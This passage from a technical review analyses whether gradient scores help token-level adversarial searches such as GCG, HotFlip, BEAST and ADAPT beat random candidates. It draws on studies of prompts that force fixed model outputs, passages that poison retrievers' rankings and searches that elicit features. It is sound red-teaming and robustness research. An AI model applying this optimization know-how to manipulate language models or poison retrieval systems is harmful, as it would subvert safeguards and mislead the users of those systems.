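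In their tests, the program moved every number in each input's embeddings a small fixed distance, with the sign of the gradient setting the direction. On Qwen3-4B, one such step changed the output as intended for 12.6 percent of inputs with exact gradients and 6.8 percent with predicted ones. The predictor handled 60.5 inputs per second, compared with 5.1 for exact gradients, so it produced about six times as many successes in the same time.

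Taking ten steps instead of one raised the success rate to 35.6 percent with exact gradients but lowered it to 3.9 percent with predicted ones. The predicted gradients were good enough for one rough step but not for steady progress over several.

Token searches such as GCG test their candidates exactly, so the main risk of a poor prediction is a worse shortlist. Suppose exact gradient scores correlate at 0.5 with the true loss changes, and predicted scores correlate at 0.8 with the exact scores. If the prediction errors are unrelated to the true changes, predicted scores correlate with the true changes at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Under the earlier assumptions of normal distributions and 32,000 tokens, recall at 64 would then fall from 18 to about 9 percent.

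Using a predicted gradient would save GCG little time. If a backward pass takes as long as two forward passes, removing it saves about 0.4 percent of the computation in a step with 512 exact tests, and about 3 percent in a step with 64. A predicted gradient is more useful when a program makes one change to each of many inputs and runs few or no exact tests, as in adversarial training.

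## Testing whether the gradient beats random candidates

A search that runs the model on hundreds of candidates and keeps the best one can lower the loss even if it picks the candidates at random. A low final loss therefore doesn't show that the gradient scores helped. Testing whether they did requires comparing the search with one that is identical except that it picks candidates at random.

### Why random candidates can work

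If a fraction p of all possible swaps counts as good, n independent random candidates all miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. As in the earlier calculation of batch sizes, the chance that at least one candidate is good is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to GCG's usual 512 tests, with 20 editable positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

| Swaps that count as good | Number of swaps | Chance that 512 random tests include one |
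|---|---:|---:|
| Best 1% | 6,400 | 99.4% |
| Best 0.5% | 3,200 | 92% |
| Best 0.1% | 640 | 40% |
| Best 0.01% | 64 | 5% |
| The single best | 1 | 0.08% |

On average, the best of 512 random swaps ranks about 1,250th out of 640,000. That is far from the best swap, but if a few thousand swaps lower the loss, 512 random candidates will usually include one of them. The search also draws new candidates at every step.

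We can roughly estimate how much a gradient shortlist should add by assuming that the true loss changes follow a normal distribution. Early in the search, the average swap raises the loss by 2 standard deviations, so 2.3 percent of swaps are improvements. Late in the search, the average swap raises it by 4 standard deviations, and only about 20 of the 640,000 swaps are improvements. The guided search draws its 512 candidates from the 256 best-scored tokens at each position.

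| Correlation of scores with true loss changes | Early: average reduction from the best of 512 | Late: chance that any of the 512 helps |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 (random candidates) | 1.0 | 1.6% |
| 0.07 | 1.2 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 51% |

The whole-vocabulary rankings in *Functional Homotopy* imply a correlation of roughly 0.07. Scores that weak speed up early progress only slightly, although a random search would still need about twice as many tests to do as well. With a correlation of 0.5, a random search would need more than 20,000 tests per step.

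### Setting up the comparison

A controlled comparison changes only the source of the candidates:

1. Start both searches from the same input, with the same editable positions, permitted tokens and rule for accepting a swap.
2. Give one search the gradient scores. For the other, replace the table of scores with new random numbers at every step.
3. Run both for the same number of steps and exact tests, and record the best loss so far after each step.
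4. Repeat this from several starts for each input. Average the differences for each input first, then compare across inputs.

In step 2, randomizing the scores is safer than randomizing the gradient. A random vector in place of the gradient would still be multiplied by the embedding matrix, which tends to give extreme scores to tokens with large embeddings, so the candidates would not be a fair sample of the vocabulary.

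A weaker baseline can make the gradient look better than it is. Ciosek and colleagues compare GCG with a "blind" baseline that fills every editable position with a random token and uses the result without running any exact tests. GCG's lead over this baseline therefore combines the benefit of the gradient with the benefit of searching.

Several starts are necessary because chance has a large effect on the result. Thompson and colleagues ran an extension of GCG 60 times on one neuron of Pythia-12B, each time from different random tokens, and the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. The kind of starting text also matters. When Cardoso and colleagues tested GCG on 50 mostly difficult features, starting from prompts written by the model led to higher activations than starting from random tokens in 62 percent of configurations.

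Giving both searches the same number of exact tests slightly favors the guided search, because it also computes a gradient at every step. If a gradient takes as long as three exact tests, as assumed earlier, a random search could run 515 tests in the time a guided step takes to run 512, which makes almost no difference. But if the guided step runs only ten tests, the random search could run 13, so comparisons with small batches should give both searches the same total computation.

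### An experiment that found no difference

*May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets et al., 2025) ran this control on GCG. For each of 50 examples from an instruction dataset, a guided search and an unguided search each looked for 20 tokens that would make a language model output one fixed word. Both started from the same random tokens and ran for 500 steps, with 512 exact tests per step. At each position, the guided search drew its candidates from the 256 tokens with the best gradient scores, and the unguided search drew them from 256 random tokens.

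The researchers subtracted the best unguided loss from the best guided loss, so a negative difference means the gradient did better. They averaged this difference over one to five runs per example. The confidence intervals in the table are calculated from the standard deviations and the number of examples.

| Runs averaged per example | Mean difference | Standard deviation across examples | 95% confidence interval for the mean |
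|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fewest | 0.7 | 8.4 | −1.7 to 3.1 |
| More | −0.1 | 3.5 | −1.1 to 0.9 |
| Most | −0.2 | 2.5 | −0.9 to 0.5 |

The guided search's wins over random candidates were about as large as its defeats, and the large differences on single examples mostly disappeared with more runs. The average loss curves of the two searches also stayed close, so there is no sign that the gradient helped the search reach the same loss sooner.

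The experiment rules out a large average benefit but not a moderate one. The last interval includes advantages of up to 0.9, and lowering the loss by that much would make the target about two and a half times as likely. With this much variation, a test would need about 4,900 examples to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1. Differences of this size can matter when comparing methods, since the distance penalty in *Faster-GCG* lowered the final loss by only 0.08 on a different task.

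A few extreme runs may also have affected the averages. Averaging five independent runs should reduce a standard deviation of 8.4 to about 3.8, but it fell to 2.5. A few very large differences could have inflated the 8.4. Medians would be less sensitive to such runs.

Pandya and colleagues suggest that this loss changes too irregularly for gradients to guide the search. The result fits that explanation, but the experiment didn't measure how well the scores ranked the swaps. If the target was very hard to reach, for example, both searches could have stalled at similar losses even with a useful ranking. Measuring recall on the same examples would help separate these explanations.

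The result also comes from a narrow setting. All 50 examples had the same target, and every search used the same prompt length and number of tests. The researchers based the setup on evaluations of models trained to resist this kind of input, but they don't name the model in this comparison. The result is good evidence that GCG can work equally well without its gradient, but weak evidence about how often this happens.

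### Where the gradient helps

In document retrieval, Su and colleagues found that candidates chosen by gradient clearly beat random ones. Their random baseline follows the same procedure as their version of HotFlip, but draws its 150 candidates per step from the whole vocabulary instead of taking the 150 tokens with the best gradient scores. As in the earlier comparison with AGGD, the table shows the percentage of new queries for which the passage reached the top 20. Standard deviations are in parentheses.

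| Retriever | NQ: gradient | NQ: random | MS MARCO: gradient | MS MARCO: random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ANCE | 65.7 (2.5) | 31.0 (4.3) | 76.2 (9.2) | 49.4 (11.2) |
| Contriever | 91.1 (0.9) | 80.2 (0.9) | 83.7 (5.9) | 66.9 (7.2) |
| Contriever-MS | 58.4 (4.5) | 32.5 (2.6) | 22.7 (12.0) | 14.0 (13.5) |
| DPR-mul | 5.4 (0.4) | 3.7 (0.9) | 9.9 (1.9) | 6.4 (2.5) |
| DPR-nq | 2.0 (0.3) | 1.7 (0.1) | 5.8 (2.0) | 2.9 (1.9) |

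The gradient beat random candidates in all ten comparisons. It also beat the random character changes that Ebrahimi and colleagues tried on news articles. On queries from five other collections, it did better in every comparison where either search had a measurable success rate. But the size of the benefit varied greatly. On NQ, the gradient more than doubled the success rate for ANCE but made little difference for DPR-nq. Random candidates alone reached 80 percent on Contriever.

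The size of the gap also depends on how high the passage must rank to count as a success. For ANCE on NQ, the guided passage ranked first for 8.7 percent of queries and the random one for 1.9 percent, a ratio of more than four to one. The guided passage reached the top 100 for 94.9 percent of queries and the random one for 71.6 percent. So a study that reports only one cutoff can make the same two searches look very different or fairly similar.

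In another test on NQ, the random search needed 900 candidates per step to match the guided search with 30. If each gradient takes as long as three exact tests, the guided search used about a twenty-seventh of the computation. Under the same normal assumptions as before, a reduction this large corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4 between the scores and the true loss changes. This estimate is rough because the test compared complete searches, while the calculation covers a single step.

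Ben-Tov and Sharif found a smaller benefit on language models when they used their TROPT library to compare 14 search methods. These included PAL, a variant of GCG that samples its candidates slightly differently, and RAL, which is PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient. They ran every method on four models with 15 inputs and three seeds each. Each run was limited to the same number of arithmetic operations, and backward passes counted toward the limit.

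The methods were ranked by the lowest loss each reached. PAL had an average rank of about 3 out of 14 and RAL about 5. Any gap above 1.48 was statistically significant, so the gradient helped this search. But ordinary GCG averaged about 4.5, which was not significantly different from RAL. HotFlip, which also uses gradients, did significantly worse than every other method. The way a search samples and tests candidates can therefore matter as much as whether it uses a gradient.

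Average ranks don't show how much lower one method's loss was than another's. The methods ranked in a similar order in a second comparison on four embedding models (rank correlation 0.94), so the order doesn't depend only on the language-model task.

### Candidates from the model's own predictions

A search without gradients can draw tokens either evenly from the vocabulary or according to the model's own next-token probabilities. The second method, called a logit swap, needs no backward pass, because the forward pass that tests a prompt also produces the probabilities. It favors tokens that fit the preceding text, whether or not they lower the loss.

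Logit swaps can find useful tokens that a gradient shortlist leaves out, such as the punctuation tokens that Cardoso and colleagues found at the bottom of the gradient ranking. In the same study, they compared GCG with BEAST, a beam search that builds a prompt from left to right using only the model's predictions. At each of ten steps, BEAST extended up to 128 partial prompts with 32 sampled tokens each and kept the best 128.

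GCG reached a higher activation than BEAST on 56.4 percent of 486 features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. If the two methods were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than 1 percent of the time. GCG did better in the early layers, while BEAST was slightly ahead in the last ones. The two methods often failed on different features.

GCG won more often than BEAST despite using less computation. BEAST ran about 41,000 exact tests per feature. GCG improved six prompts at once for 50 steps, testing 32 candidates per prompt at each step, for a total of 9,600 tests and 300 gradients, or 10,500 tests if each gradient counts as three. BEAST's prompts grew from one token to ten, so many of its tests were shorter, but it still processed about twice as many tokens as GCG. However, BEAST could only add tokens to the end and never revised earlier ones, so it may have lost because of that restriction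 rather than because it lacked a gradient.

ADAPT combines the two approaches. It finds its starting prompts with a beam search, then chooses between gradient swaps and logit swaps with equal probability at each step. It beat GCG on 70.4 percent of these features and BEAST on 84.0 percent. These results fit the finding that GCG and BEAST fail on different features, but ADAPT also runs extra tests in its initial beam search, which begins with 5,000 single tokens.

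Mixing the two kinds of candidates isn't enough on its own. An extended version of Thompson and colleagues' search also uses both, and GCG beat it on 63.2 percent of the features. The extended search penalizes unnatural text, and its candidates tend to become variations of one prompt, which may explain the result. A cleaner test would start from ADAPT's initial prompts and compare gradient swaps alone, logit swaps alone and a mixture of the two, with the same amount of computation for each.

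### What may decide the outcome

At least five conditions could affect how much the gradient helps: the number of tests per step, the depth of the model, the smoothness of the loss, the size of the vocabulary and how close the search is to its end. Of these studies, only the one by Su and colleagues directly compared the gradient with random candidates while varying one of these conditions, the number of tests per step. Cardoso and colleagues varied depth, but they compared two different kinds of search. The evidence on the other three conditions is theoretical or indirect.

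**Tests per step (tested in retrieval).** On three retrievers, gradient-guided search mostly kept its lead over random search when testing 30, 60, 90 or 150 candidates per step. Pandya and colleagues tested 512 and found no difference. The larger number might explain their result, but in the normal calculation with a correlation of 0.5, the guided search's lead shrinks only from 1.2 standard deviations with eight tests to 1.0 with 512. More tests should hide the benefit mainly when both searches get close to the lowest loss they can reach. Repeating their experiment with 32 tests per step would check whether the number of tests explains the result.

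**Depth** has been tested only indirectly. The gradient for a feature in layer 3 passes through far fewer layers than one for a feature in layer 25, so it is less affected by curvature. This could explain GCG's advantage in early layers. Alternatively, features in late layers may be more closely tied to the model's next-token predictions, which BEAST uses to choose its candidates. Depth can't explain all the differences between models, because ANCE and DPR-nq both have 12 layers, yet the gradient helped much more on ANCE.

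**Smoothness (supported by theory).** *Oops I Took A Gradient* (2021) studies a related task, sampling from a probability distribution over discrete inputs. Its method uses first-order estimates to choose which entry of the input to change. The paper proves that this method loses at most a constant factor in efficiency per step compared with one that calculates every change exactly. That factor depends on how quickly the gradient can change and how large the permitted changes are. The theorem compares estimates with exact values, not with random choices, so it doesn't show how much curvature would make the gradient useless. None of the comparisons with random candidates measured curvature.

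**Vocabulary size (tested only indirectly).** If the share of tokens that lower the loss stays the same, random sampling works equally well for small and large vocabularies. Size matters when only one particular token lowers the loss, as with a feature that responds to a single word. With 20 positions and 32,000 tokens, testing 512 random swaps at each of 500 steps gives a 33 percent chance of trying one particular swap. With Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, the chance is 5 percent.

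At the opposite extreme, *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) tests GCG on small transformers with a vocabulary of two tokens. Each position then has only one possible swap, and a shortlist of two tokens per position contains the whole vocabulary. The gradient therefore has no effect on which tokens the search can choose, but GCG still computes a backward pass at every step.

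**Stage of the search.** The gradient should help most near the end of a search, when improvements are rare, though this has not been tested separately. In the calculation above, 512 random candidates then have a 1.6 percent chance of including an improvement, compared with 51 percent for candidates from a shortlist with a correlation of 0.5. But the correlation may change during a search. Pandya and colleagues' loss curves showed no late advantage for the gradient, perhaps because the scores were too weak or because improvements never became rare enough. To test this directly, a researcher could save the input at several points in one search, then take one guided and one random step from each, with enough repeats to average out luck.
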